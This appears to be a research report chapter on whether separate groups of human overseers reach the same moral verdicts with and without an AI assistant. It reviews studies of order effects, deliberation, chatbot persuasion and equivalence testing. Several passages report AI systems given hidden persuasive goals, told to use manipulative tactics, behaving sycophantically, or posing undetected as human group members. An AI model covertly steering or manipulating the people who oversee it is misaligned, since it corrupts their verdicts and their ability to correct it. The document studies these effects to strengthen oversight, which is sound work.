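In the hospital example, 70% approved with the assistant and 32% without it. This 38-point gap is evidence about the assistant only if separate unexposed groups normally differ by much less. The nearest evidence comes from experiments without AI on philosophers, survey respondents, citizens and social scientists.

As in the random-walk example, a group's average can stay steady even when its members disagree widely, as long as they answer privately. The averages of separate groups diverge when something pushes many members of one group in the same direction, such as the order in which they all read the cases or the opinion of whoever spoke first.

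### Moral judgments that depend on order and wording

We might expect philosophers to make stable moral judgments, since many already know the standard puzzle cases and their training should help them notice irrelevant influences. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an "expertise defense" based on this idea, which holds that we can learn little about experts from experiments on laypeople.

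Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the defense with versions of the trolley problem, among other cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 54% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who read Push first. The figures for academics in other fields were almost the same, at 55% and 71%.

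The follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of the boxcar, so there is no physical contact. The table gives the share of all participants who rated both acts the same.

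| Pair of cases | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Most of the movement was in Switch. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, its average rating went from slightly good (3.2) when people read it first to slightly bad (4.2) when they read it second. Philosophers were no less affected than other people, even when they said they had held a stable opinion on the problem before the experiment. Researchers therefore can't find overseers with stable verdicts just by asking people how settled their views are.

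Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after each case, and the instructions encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the situation. They took about twice as long over the first case as the others (a median of 98 seconds against 49), but the order of the cases affected their verdicts just as much. Reflection did make them less likely to rate the two acts the same (39% did, compared with 54% of the others). If researchers compared overseers who had used an AI with overseers who had answered at once, the extra thinking alone could produce a difference this large.

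The participants reflected for only a minute and a half and had nobody to argue with, so the experiment can't show that order effects would survive a week of discussion. Reading about the pushed man may also have reminded some of them that diverting the boxcar kills someone too, which would be a fair reason to judge the diversion more harshly.

The effect of wording is harder to explain as learning. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. When problems like this came first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble if the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did if the same options were described in terms of lives saved. In the second problem, people's answers drifted toward whatever the first problem's wording had favored. That counts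 against the possibility that readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option better than it looks. If they had, the same wording should have worked equally well in the second problem.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues from earlier experiments that order affects only verdicts on acts people normally find acceptable, and only when they have just judged an act they find unacceptable. The later trolley results partly fit. Verdicts on Switch moved by a full point, while verdicts on Push, the act people condemned most, moved by 0.3. Since verdicts on Push did move, the claim that order affects only acceptable acts is too strong. If the pattern holds for overseers, someone who has just read about an AI system lying to a patient may judge the hospital system's silence more harshly than someone who reads about the silence first.

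The evidence is mixed on whether general principles are steadier. In the 2012 experiment, order also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than killing them as a side effect. Of those who read Switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of the others. In the 2015 experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

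Order effects needn't spoil a comparison between two groups. If half of each group reads Push first and the other half reads Switch first, then by the figures in the table about 35% of each group will rate the acts the same, even though each person's verdict still depends on the order they got. An assistant that always began with Push would raise that share to 45% among its users, and the comparison would detect the difference if the groups were large enough.

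### What happens when people hear one another's opinions

Giving each person a random order doesn't help if members of a group influence one another. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, showed how much this influence can make similar groups differ. They randomly divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten separate "worlds" of roughly 230 people each and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In two of the worlds, people answered without seeing anyone else's answers. In the other eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

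In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight they often did, but which party was more likely to agree varied from world to world. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about student character and most Republicans disagreed, while in four others it was the reverse. Such reversals occurred on 13 of the 20 issues. For any two of these eight worlds, there was a 49% chance that the party more likely to agree on a given issue would differ, about the same as a coin toss.

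The difference came largely from the first few people to answer. The gap between the parties among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The answers people gave without any influence predicted that later gap less well, with a correlation that the paper reports as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The worlds also did not become more alike as more people took part, so a larger unexposed group would not necessarily be more reliable.

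The experiment favored such cascades because Macy and colleagues had chosen issues on which few people held firm opinions and had asked participants to answer "as a" Democrat or Republican. Overseers reading a hospital record have no party line to follow, and most will have some reaction of their own. In a second version with 2,310 people, participants had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100, before giving their own opinion. Social influence weakened, and the uninfluenced answers became a better predictor (0.69) than the first ten participants (0.42). The researchers attribute this to the extra tasks drawing attention to the issue itself. If they are right, asking overseers to write down their reasons before they hear anyone else's verdict should make separate groups agree more closely.

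The experiment also measured the gap between parties, not overall support. A world where 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a ban has the same overall support as one where the figures are reversed. Overall support may therefore have varied less between worlds than the parties' positions did.

Macy's participants saw only which party was ahead, but those in a Colorado study talked to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens in groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so people in the two cities were further apart after discussing the same questions. According to Sunstein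 (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, discussion tends to move groups further in the direction their members already leaned.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes discussion will bring everyone to the same view. It is less of a problem for the unexposed test, because the starting opinions predicted which way each city would move. If researchers assign overseers at random, only bad luck would produce groups with starting opinions as different as Boulder's and Colorado Springs's. Polarization even helps in interpreting the hospital example. Only 30% of overseers approved of the silence at first, so ordinary discussion would probably lower approval. It could not easily explain a rise to 70%, although it could explain a rise from 60% to 75%.

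Discussion is most likely to push groups toward different verdicts when opinion starts evenly divided. Suppose half of all overseers approve at first and researchers seat them at random at tables of eight. About 36% of the tables will start with a majority in favor and another 36% with a majority against. Discussion may push these tables in opposite directions. If only 30% of overseers approve at first, just 6% of tables will start with a majority in favor.

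Researchers can estimate how much uncertainty this adds. When members of a group influence one another, their verdicts become correlated, and each additional person provides less new information. If *m* people talk together and the correlation between any two of their verdicts is ρ, then

*variance of the average = (variance if they answered privately) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].*

The earlier margin of error of about 22 points, for the difference between two groups of 40, assumes that people reach their verdicts privately. If each group deliberates in one room and ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure), the variance is 4.9 times as large and the margin grows to about 48 points, so a gap of 38 points would fall within it. If each group sits at five separate tables of eight, with the same ρ, the margin is about 29 points and the 38-point gap would exceed it.

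### Deliberations that moved the same way

The best evidence that separate groups can change their views in the same direction comes from Texas, where eight electric utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 on how to meet their customers' future energy needs. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method, and his colleagues drew a new random sample of customers for each utility. Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%. In each of the first three polls, the share whose first choice was renewables also fell, while the share whose first choice was conservation rose.

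The Texas groups differed from the Colorado ones in two ways that probably mattered. Each Texas poll recruited a cross-section of customers, so the discussions were not mainly among people who already agreed. Participants also received balanced briefing materials and could question experts. Many customers probably knew little about what different kinds of power cost, and new facts can move people in the same direction whatever their politics.

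An average over eight polls doesn't show how similar their final results were. The polls also shared a method and took place in one state within a few years, so they show that different samples respond alike to similar treatment, but not that other organizers with other briefing papers would have found the same thing. If the materials made renewables sound better than they were, all eight samples could have made the same mistake.

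Researchers running the unexposed test can treat separate groups similarly. Two unexposed groups of overseers given the same hospital record and the same documents are more like two Texas polls than two Colorado cities. It is reasonable to expect them to move in the same direction, at least where the documents contain facts that most overseers didn't know.

The two trolley experiments also suggest that a change in the share of people who give a verdict may be easier to replicate than the share itself. For the second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman avoided the university departments they had contacted before. A much smaller share of people rated Push and Switch the same than in the first experiment, perhaps because the scenarios and instructions differed. But reading Switch second raised that share by 21 points, close to the 19 points among philosophers three years earlier. The formula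 for the AI's effect also compares changes, so it may still work when two studies start at different levels.

### Researchers who analyze the same data

Overseers also have to interpret what they read, and even experts working from identical material can interpret it very differently. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organizers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

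Part of the disagreement may have been about what the question meant. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data included six measures of policy support, on matters as different as pensions and housing, and at least two measures of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that their setup imitates a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

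That is a fair defense of the study, but Engzell's point matters more for anyone designing a test for overseers. If the only question is whether the AI system acted "acceptably", one overseer may consider whether it broke a hospital rule and another whether it was kind to the patient, even though they may agree on both. A developer who asks about rule-breaking and kindness separately will probably get more consistent answers from separate groups.

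The title of a letter by Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) summarizes another criticism, about how the teams turned numbers into conclusions: *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*. *Reply to Mathur et al*, by the study's organizers, accepts that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. It adds that the share of a team's results that were statistically significant was by far the best predictor of its conclusion, explaining 25% of the variation. Two teams with similar small estimates could therefore reach different conclusions if one had more statistically significant results. The same can happen with overseers, since a person who is 48% confident that the system acted acceptably and one who is 52% confident will give opposite verdicts.

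Agreement could also be unusually low on a single contested hypothesis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 100 published studies. At least five new analysts reanalysed the original data for each study, producing 504 reanalyses in total. Only 34% of the estimates that could be compared were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

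Agreement was better for experiments, where 44% of estimates fell within the narrow range, than for observational studies, where 28% did. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise more highly were no closer to the original results. All the analysts knew which claim they were testing, which may have inclined some toward it, so people who start without a claim to test might agree less often.

In this study, direction was much easier to reproduce than size. Something similar may be true of overseers. Two unexposed groups could then both reliably move toward approval, even if one finished at 55% and the other at 68%. But the direction is only reproducible when the change is fairly large. If the true change is 2 points, whether a group appears to move up or down will often depend on chance.

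*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) uses a three-stage design to find out which choices make researchers' results differ, separating decisions such as data cleaning from others. Researchers could use a similar design with overseers. Some unexposed groups would judge the record however they liked, others would get a more precise question, and a third set would get the precise question and a fixed list of considerations. If verdicts were much closer among the groups given the precise question, vague wording had caused much of the disagreement.

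### When a failure to reproduce carries weight

Random assignment and careful procedure can control much of this spread, though the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause of the spread | When it moves group averages apart | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order of cases | Each group has its own order | Give each person a random order |
| Early opinions | People see others' verdicts before giving their own | Collect private verdicts first |
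| Group make-up | Groups start with different leanings | Assign people at random to mixed groups |
| Choices of interpretation | The question is vague or the groups are small | Ask a narrower question of more people |

Even then, some cases will be more stable than others. The test suits verdicts on clear questions where most people react the same way at first. People thought badly of Push in either order, with average ratings of 5.5 and 5.2. If overseers came to approve of an act like that after talking to an AI, and several unexposed groups continued to condemn it, that would be strong evidence that the AI had caused the change. But the average rating for Switch crossed the neutral point when only the order changed. A failure to reproduce a change in a case like that is hard to interpret unless the exposed and unexposed groups had the same mix of orders and the gap between them was large.

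The 38-point gap in the hospital example is larger than the 21 to 24 points that order produced in the trolley cases, but smaller than the 47 points that wording produced among philosophers. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of measurement. It suggests that a developer shouldn't dismiss a gap of that size as ordinary noise if both groups read the same words, but should give it little weight if the assistant summarized the record for only one group.

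None of these experiments followed separate groups through weeks of reflection on the same moral case, and they differ in how much they can tell us about overseers. The trolley studies are closest in subject, since they asked people to judge whether an act was right, but participants thought for minutes at most. The research teams had far more decisions to make than someone reading one hospital record, so they probably disagreed more than overseers would. Party loyalty had a strong effect in Macy's worlds and may have had one in Colorado, but it would matter much less for a hospital's AI system than for a politically charged case. Participants in the Texas polls did deliberate, but about energy policy, where people could change their minds largely because of facts about cost.

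Developers would therefore have to measure how much groups differ themselves, by running several unexposed groups on the cases they care about before comparing any of them with an exposed group. With the reproduction rates assumed earlier, 80% for learning and 20% for mere influence, a failure to reproduce the verdict lowered the probability of learning from 50% to 20%. On an unstable case, a group's average might be almost anything. If the reproduction rates there were 50% for learning and 40% for influence, a failure would lower the probability of learning only from 50% to 45%.

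## Experiments that compare AI-influenced changes with other changes

Several experiments have compared changes of mind that involved an AI with changes that did not, but none is a full trial of unexposed reflection. They differ most in what the people without the AI were doing, which ranges from chatting about travel to discussing the same dilemma with other humans. The more these people thought about the question, the better the comparison can show whether the AI was needed.

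### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closest in *DeliberationBench*, where they asked whether conversations with chatbots change people's policy views in the same way as deliberative polls do.

Deliberative polls are meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it. Participants receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They rate a set of proposals before and after this process, often on a scale from 0 to 10. The method dates from the 1980s, and according to Kroner Dale and colleagues, organizers have held more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries.

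A deliberative poll is in effect a short, practical version of idealized deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues chose it as their standard because people can accept it as fair without first agreeing on which way opinion should move. They acknowledge that it isn't free of bias, since someone has to decide what goes into the briefing materials.

*DeliberationBench* used four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. The polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics. According to the paper's supplement, 29 of the proposals concern US policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 concern chatbots, such as whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

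The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, had a text conversation with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the control group chatted about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

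For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations. An association this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and 1% for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). Changes in the control group showed no clear association with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

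The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 much lower. A developer who compared the models only with each other would have found nothing unusual. If all six shared a bias, only a comparison with people who had used none of them would reveal it.

The polls brought people closer together, but the chatbots did not. Deliberation narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap widened by 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Individual opinions also became less spread out in the polls on US policy and slightly more spread out after the conversations, although this increase was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07).

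A poll and a chatbot can produce the same average change while affecting groups differently. Suppose a proposal is rated by equal numbers of Democrats, who start at 7, and Republicans, who start at 4. The poll leaves Democrats at 7 and moves Republicans to 5, while the chatbot raises both parties by half a point. The overall average rises from 5.5 to 6 either way, but the gap between the parties falls to 2 with the poll and stays at 3 with the chatbot.

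Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that sycophancy may be responsible, since chatbots are more prone to it than political opponents. A simpler possibility is that people in a deliberative poll meet their opponents, unlike people alone with a chatbot. If so, a private conversation with a well-informed human might have left the gap just as wide.

### How much the match with the polls shows

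Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people changed their views because they discussed the issue, not because they thought about it independently. Their control group can't establish this, because its members talked about travel and had little reason to think about the issue. It does show that chatting with an AI about something else was not enough to produce the change. People who spent ten minutes thinking about a wealth tax on their own might have moved just as far as those who discussed it with a chatbot, but the experiment had no such group. The five-group comparison described earlier would include one.

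The control group was also a third as large as the group that discussed policy, so its averages are about 1.7 times as noisy, which can hide an association. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

The people who took part in the polls are closer to an unexposed group, since they reflected on the proposals without a chatbot's help. But they were different people from those who talked to the chatbot, and they answered two or more years earlier and spent far longer on the questions. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. These differences make the agreement more impressive, because it is surprising that ten minutes with a chatbot would produce results similar to those of a whole program of briefings and debate. They also make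 any disagreement harder to interpret. If people who talked to a chatbot rejected a proposal that the 2019 participants had come to support, the cause might be the AI or six years of news.

A correlation between average changes also doesn't mean that people reached the same verdict on each proposal. In this invented example, the correlation is perfect.

| Proposal | Average change in the poll | Average change with the chatbot |
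|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| B | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The poll made all three proposals more popular, while the chatbot made two of them less popular. A uniform shift across proposals doesn't affect the correlation, so an AI that left support for every proposal a full point lower than the poll did would score as well as one that matched the poll exactly. A developer who trains on overseers' verdicts needs to know about such a shift, because it could turn many acceptances into rejections.

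The p-values don't measure how close the match was, either. With 29 unrelated proposals, a correlation of 0.43 would produce a p-value of 0.02, and the poll results would then account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbot results. The true correlation may well be higher, because proposals on the same topic are related, which makes a low p-value harder to reach. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that noise in both sets of averages makes the association look weaker than it is.

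They also treat each poll's result as what deliberation would normally produce. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. The Texas energy polls offer some support for this, but the four polls in DeliberationBench each covered different proposals, so they can't show how much the results would vary if a poll were repeated. If two polls on the same proposals agreed with each other no better than the chatbots agreed with the polls, it would be unreasonable to expect the chatbots to match the polls more closely.

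Even a perfect match would not show why people changed their minds. Kroner Dale and colleagues note that a model might move people in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side.

### Moral judgments that moved both ways

In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, five-minute conversations with a chatbot made lenient people stricter and strict people more lenient.

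The chatbot was instructed to make people stricter by emphasizing points such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives, and to make them more lenient by emphasizing motives, the pressure of the situation and whether the harm could be undone. All of these can be relevant to whether a manager was wrong to promote his relative, and a person who hears any of them may learn something. But which ones people heard depended on their own first ratings. If the conversations had only helped people understand the case, reversing the chatbot's goal should not have reversed the direction in which their judgments moved.

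Both groups may have learned. The researchers had picked scenarios with average ratings between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 9 in a pilot study, near the middle of the scale. Strict and lenient participants therefore both moved toward what other people thought, as they might have done after hearing points they had overlooked. A better test would choose the chatbot's direction at random. If some people who started at 7 went up to 8 and others went down to 6 on the same scenario, at most one group could be approaching the right answer. Teng and colleagues randomized the direction only for ratings of exactly 5.

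The effect appeared to grow over the next two weeks. The shift in the chatbot's direction averaged 9% of a person's first rating right after the conversation and 16% at the follow-up, when 47 of the 53 participants responded. In the control condition, where people rated similar scenarios but chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs, the average shifts were −2% and 3%.

These two sets of figures are not quite comparable. With the persuasive chatbot, a move toward the middle usually counted as positive whichever side it came from, but in the control condition rises and falls canceled out. Ordinary drift toward the middle would therefore inflate only the first set. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Ratings still moved more with the persuasive chatbot during the five-minute conversation, so drift does not explain the immediate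 effect.

The evidence that the change got stronger is weaker than the evidence that it lasted. The persuaded ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two weeks later. Over the same period, the high ratings in the control condition fell significantly without any persuasion, which probably narrowed the difference between the two conditions for those ratings.

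The persuasive chatbot had less effect on opinions about punishment. It shifted them slightly at first, but after two weeks they did not differ overall from those in the control condition. We might expect someone who has truly come to see an act as less wrong to want a lighter punishment for it. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgment, and that they had not told the chatbot to change people's opinions about it.

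### An AI's reasons and a human majority

Both of these control groups talked to a chatbot about something else. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) instead compared an AI's influence on moral verdicts with that of other people.

In Moscow, the researchers randomly assigned 165 people to four groups. Everyone answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. The control group answered without hearing anyone else's view. Each person in the human group joined a video call with six of the researchers' confederates, who all gave the same scripted answers. The participant always spoke third from last. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the script went against the verdicts people normally give. The other two groups heard recordings in a synthesized voice, which they believed were an AI's answers. For one of these groups, the recordings also included a reason in a sentence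 or two, such as minimizing harm.

| Source of the scripted answers | Average score (lower means more conformity) |
|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 |
| "AI" with reasons | 1.23 |
| "AI" without reasons | 1.56 |

People conformed significantly less to the AI that gave no reasons than to either of the other sources, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper's explanation of the score is confusing because it takes the reference answers from the control group, whose verdicts the script was meant to oppose.

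The two AI groups heard the same verdicts, so the difference between them is good evidence that the reasons mattered. In the interviews, people who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or poorly trained, while those who had heard reasons often described it as knowledgeable about ethics. This could reassure someone who worries that people simply obey machines, but the reasons worked even though the researchers had chosen the verdicts first and then found reasons to fit them.

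The comparison with humans is harder to interpret because six people spoke in the human group and only one AI spoke in the AI group, and the paper doesn't describe the people giving any reasons. To find out whether a reason is more persuasive when it comes from an AI, researchers would need another group in which a person gave the same reasons as the AI.

Venerina and colleagues also asked participants to enter each answer on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Most people who went along with the human majority apparently did so only out loud, whereas those who followed the AI's reasoning seem to have accepted it. One of them told an interviewer, "I was making this decision entirely on my own." Researchers who recorded only what an unexposed group said in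 discussion could therefore greatly overestimate how many of its members had changed their minds.

### One-sided cards and one-sided conversations

The comparison group in Google DeepMind's manipulation study did receive arguments about the question, on the one-sided information cards described earlier. For this research, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, investments and nutritional supplements, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

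The AI, Gemini 3 Pro, had the hidden goal of promoting one side in every conversation. In one condition, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

| Subject | AI told to manipulate, compared with cards | AI told not to deceive, compared with cards |
|---|---|---|
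| Public policy | Changed beliefs more often | Changed beliefs more often |
| Investments | Changed beliefs more often | Changed beliefs more often |
| Supplements | Reversed more preferences | Strengthened fewer preferences |

The cards are a stricter comparison than a chat about travel because they show how far people move when they read a biased selection of arguments without an AI. For supplements, the cards strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the AI that had been told not to deceive did. So an AI with a hidden goal is not always more persuasive than cards shown on a screen.

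In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often. A reviewer who counted the tactics would have thought the first version much more dangerous. This supports measuring how people's verdicts change as well as reading what the AI wrote.

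The extra effect of the conversations may come from pressure or from the AI answering a person's particular doubts, which a card can't do. The study does not separate the two, so the extra effect is not necessarily manipulation. Effects also varied by country. Of 24 statistical comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 found a significant difference, so a developer shouldn't assume that test results from American overseers will hold for Indian ones.

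### Chatbots and people's own research

A person without an AI can also look for evidence. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of these topics, and their ratings on the other two showed how much answers changed without research.

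Research made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The improvement was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the estimated difference between the tools was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The two groups also spent similar amounts of time, about 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine.

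After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount in both groups. Since people who did their own searching moved in the same direction as those who used chatbots, the cause was probably something the two groups had in common, such as the available information or the act of researching. Someone who had tested only the chatbots might have attributed the change to a left-wing bias in them. The unexposed test looks for changes like this one, which also happen without the AI.

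The results are less conclusive than "as effectively" suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible. The whole interval would have to lie inside that range to show that the tools were equivalent, but it extends well beyond it on both sides. Chatbots could have been noticeably better or worse than search, by up to half the improvement from research itself.

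In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to be persuasive and another to be sycophantic. Neither changed people's beliefs significantly more than the ordinary version. The instructions may have had little effect on what GPT-4o wrote, or the measurements may have been too coarse to detect the difference. If the measurements were too coarse, the close match between chatbots and search is also less reassuring. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most search engines now offer AI-generated summaries.

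Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, added a group with no outside help. In two US survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than this group, but their results did not differ substantially from those of people who used Google. This suggests that the learning came more from access to information than from the AI itself. That may not hold for moral verdicts, where people could have all the facts and still overlook a reason.

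### Groups with undisclosed AI members

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) came close to the right design for a moral question. They placed 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, and others had one or two AI members that the humans had not been told about. Each person did a task alone, discussed it with their group for ten minutes, and then did it alone again. About 300 of them had to say what a self-driving car should do when it must endanger either its passenger or several pedestrians.

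All these participants therefore had the same case and the same amount of time, and the all-human groups served as the unexposed comparison. The researchers scored how well people reasoned about the car but did not report their verdicts. Individuals' ethical reasoning improved by about the same amount with and without an AI in the group, but this does not show whether the AI members moved people toward saving the passenger or the pedestrians. The data needed to check probably exist, since everyone responded to the dilemma both before and after the discussion.

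The AIs, some instructed to be supportive and others contrarian, did change how the discussions went. In groups with two humans, a supportive AI improved the quality of discussion across the three tasks, while a contrarian one lowered it and made people feel less safe about speaking up. But how pleasant people find working with an AI is a poor guide to whether it has helped them. On a wilderness survival exercise, which has an expert answer for comparison, people improved more after working with a contrarian AI than in all-human groups.

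Participants identified only 31% of the AI members as AIs, and they mistook 28% of the humans for AIs. Yan and colleagues had designed their AIs to pass as human, but the result still matters to anyone who recruits an unexposed group online and lets its members talk by text, because the members may not notice if one of them is an AI or is pasting in an AI's replies.

### What each experiment held equal

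Some experiments have studied people whose task is closer to an overseer's, like the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar trial in which people checked requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond. An AI assistant made them faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Both studies had an answer key, so the researchers could tell whether the AI had helped without relying on an unexposed group's opinion.

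A search found no experiment that gave real overseers the same evidence and time, with and without an AI, and then compared how their verdicts changed. The table shows how far each of the main experiments falls short of this design.

| Experiment | Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues, control group | Chat about travel | Survey questions and choice of chatbots | Thought about the topic |
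| Hewitt and colleagues, polls | Deliberative polls without AI | Proposals | People, year, time and evidence |
| Teng and colleagues | Chat about neutral subjects | People and five minutes of conversation | Discussion of the moral scenario |
| Venerina and colleagues | Scripted human majority | Dilemmas and scripted verdicts | Number of speakers and reasons given |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided information cards | Topic and a bias toward one side | Content and form of the arguments |
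| Luettgau and colleagues | Internet search | Topics and, roughly, time | Evidence that people found |
| Yan and colleagues | All-human groups | Task, group size and ten minutes of discussion | Arguments that people heard |
| Jain and colleagues | Raters without assistance | Sentences to check | Evidence supplied by the AI |

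## How much divergence to tolerate

Suppose that 28 of 40 exposed overseers (70%) end up approving of the hospital system's silence, compared with 22 of 40 unexposed overseers (55%). If the assistant had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.16). This difference isn't significant by the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so researchers can't conclude either that the assistant changed anything or that the two groups agreed.

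Treating a non-significant result as showing that two groups are alike is a common mistake. About half of research papers and conference presentations make it, according to the University of Oxford, which announced a paper on the subject in August 2026. The groups may differ, but the study may have been too small or too noisy to show it. Here the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −6 to 36 points. The assistant may have slightly lowered approval, or it may have persuaded a third of the overseers to approve.

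### Testing for agreement

To show that two groups agree, researchers have to rule out differences large enough to matter. The psychologist Daniël Lakens explains the standard method in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. Researchers first decide how large a difference they can ignore. For overseers, this is the *tolerance margin*, the largest gap between exposed and unexposed verdicts that a developer will treat as agreement. Researchers then run two one-sided tests to rule out gaps beyond the margin, one in each direction.

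In the example, the standard error of the gap is 10.7 points. With a margin of 10 points, the two tests are:

*Is exposed approval lower by 10 points or more? (15 + 10) / 10.7 = 2.3*

*Is exposed approval higher by 10 points or more? (15 − 10) / 10.7 = 0.5*

The groups pass if the first number is above 1.96 and the second is below −1.96. The data rule out a large fall in approval but not a large rise, so the study settles nothing. As in the comparison of chatbots with search engines, it is quicker to check whether the whole 95% interval lies inside the margin. (Lakens uses a 90% interval, which allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring agreement instead of 2.5%.)

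| People per group | Exposed and unexposed approval | 95% interval for the gap | Result with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% and 55% | −6 to 36 | Inconclusive |
| 176 | 70% and 55% | 5 to 25 | A real gap, but perhaps a tolerable one |
| 1,000 | 70% and 55% | 11 to 19 | Too large to tolerate |
| 1,000 | 70% and 65% | 1 to 9 | A real gap, small enough to tolerate |

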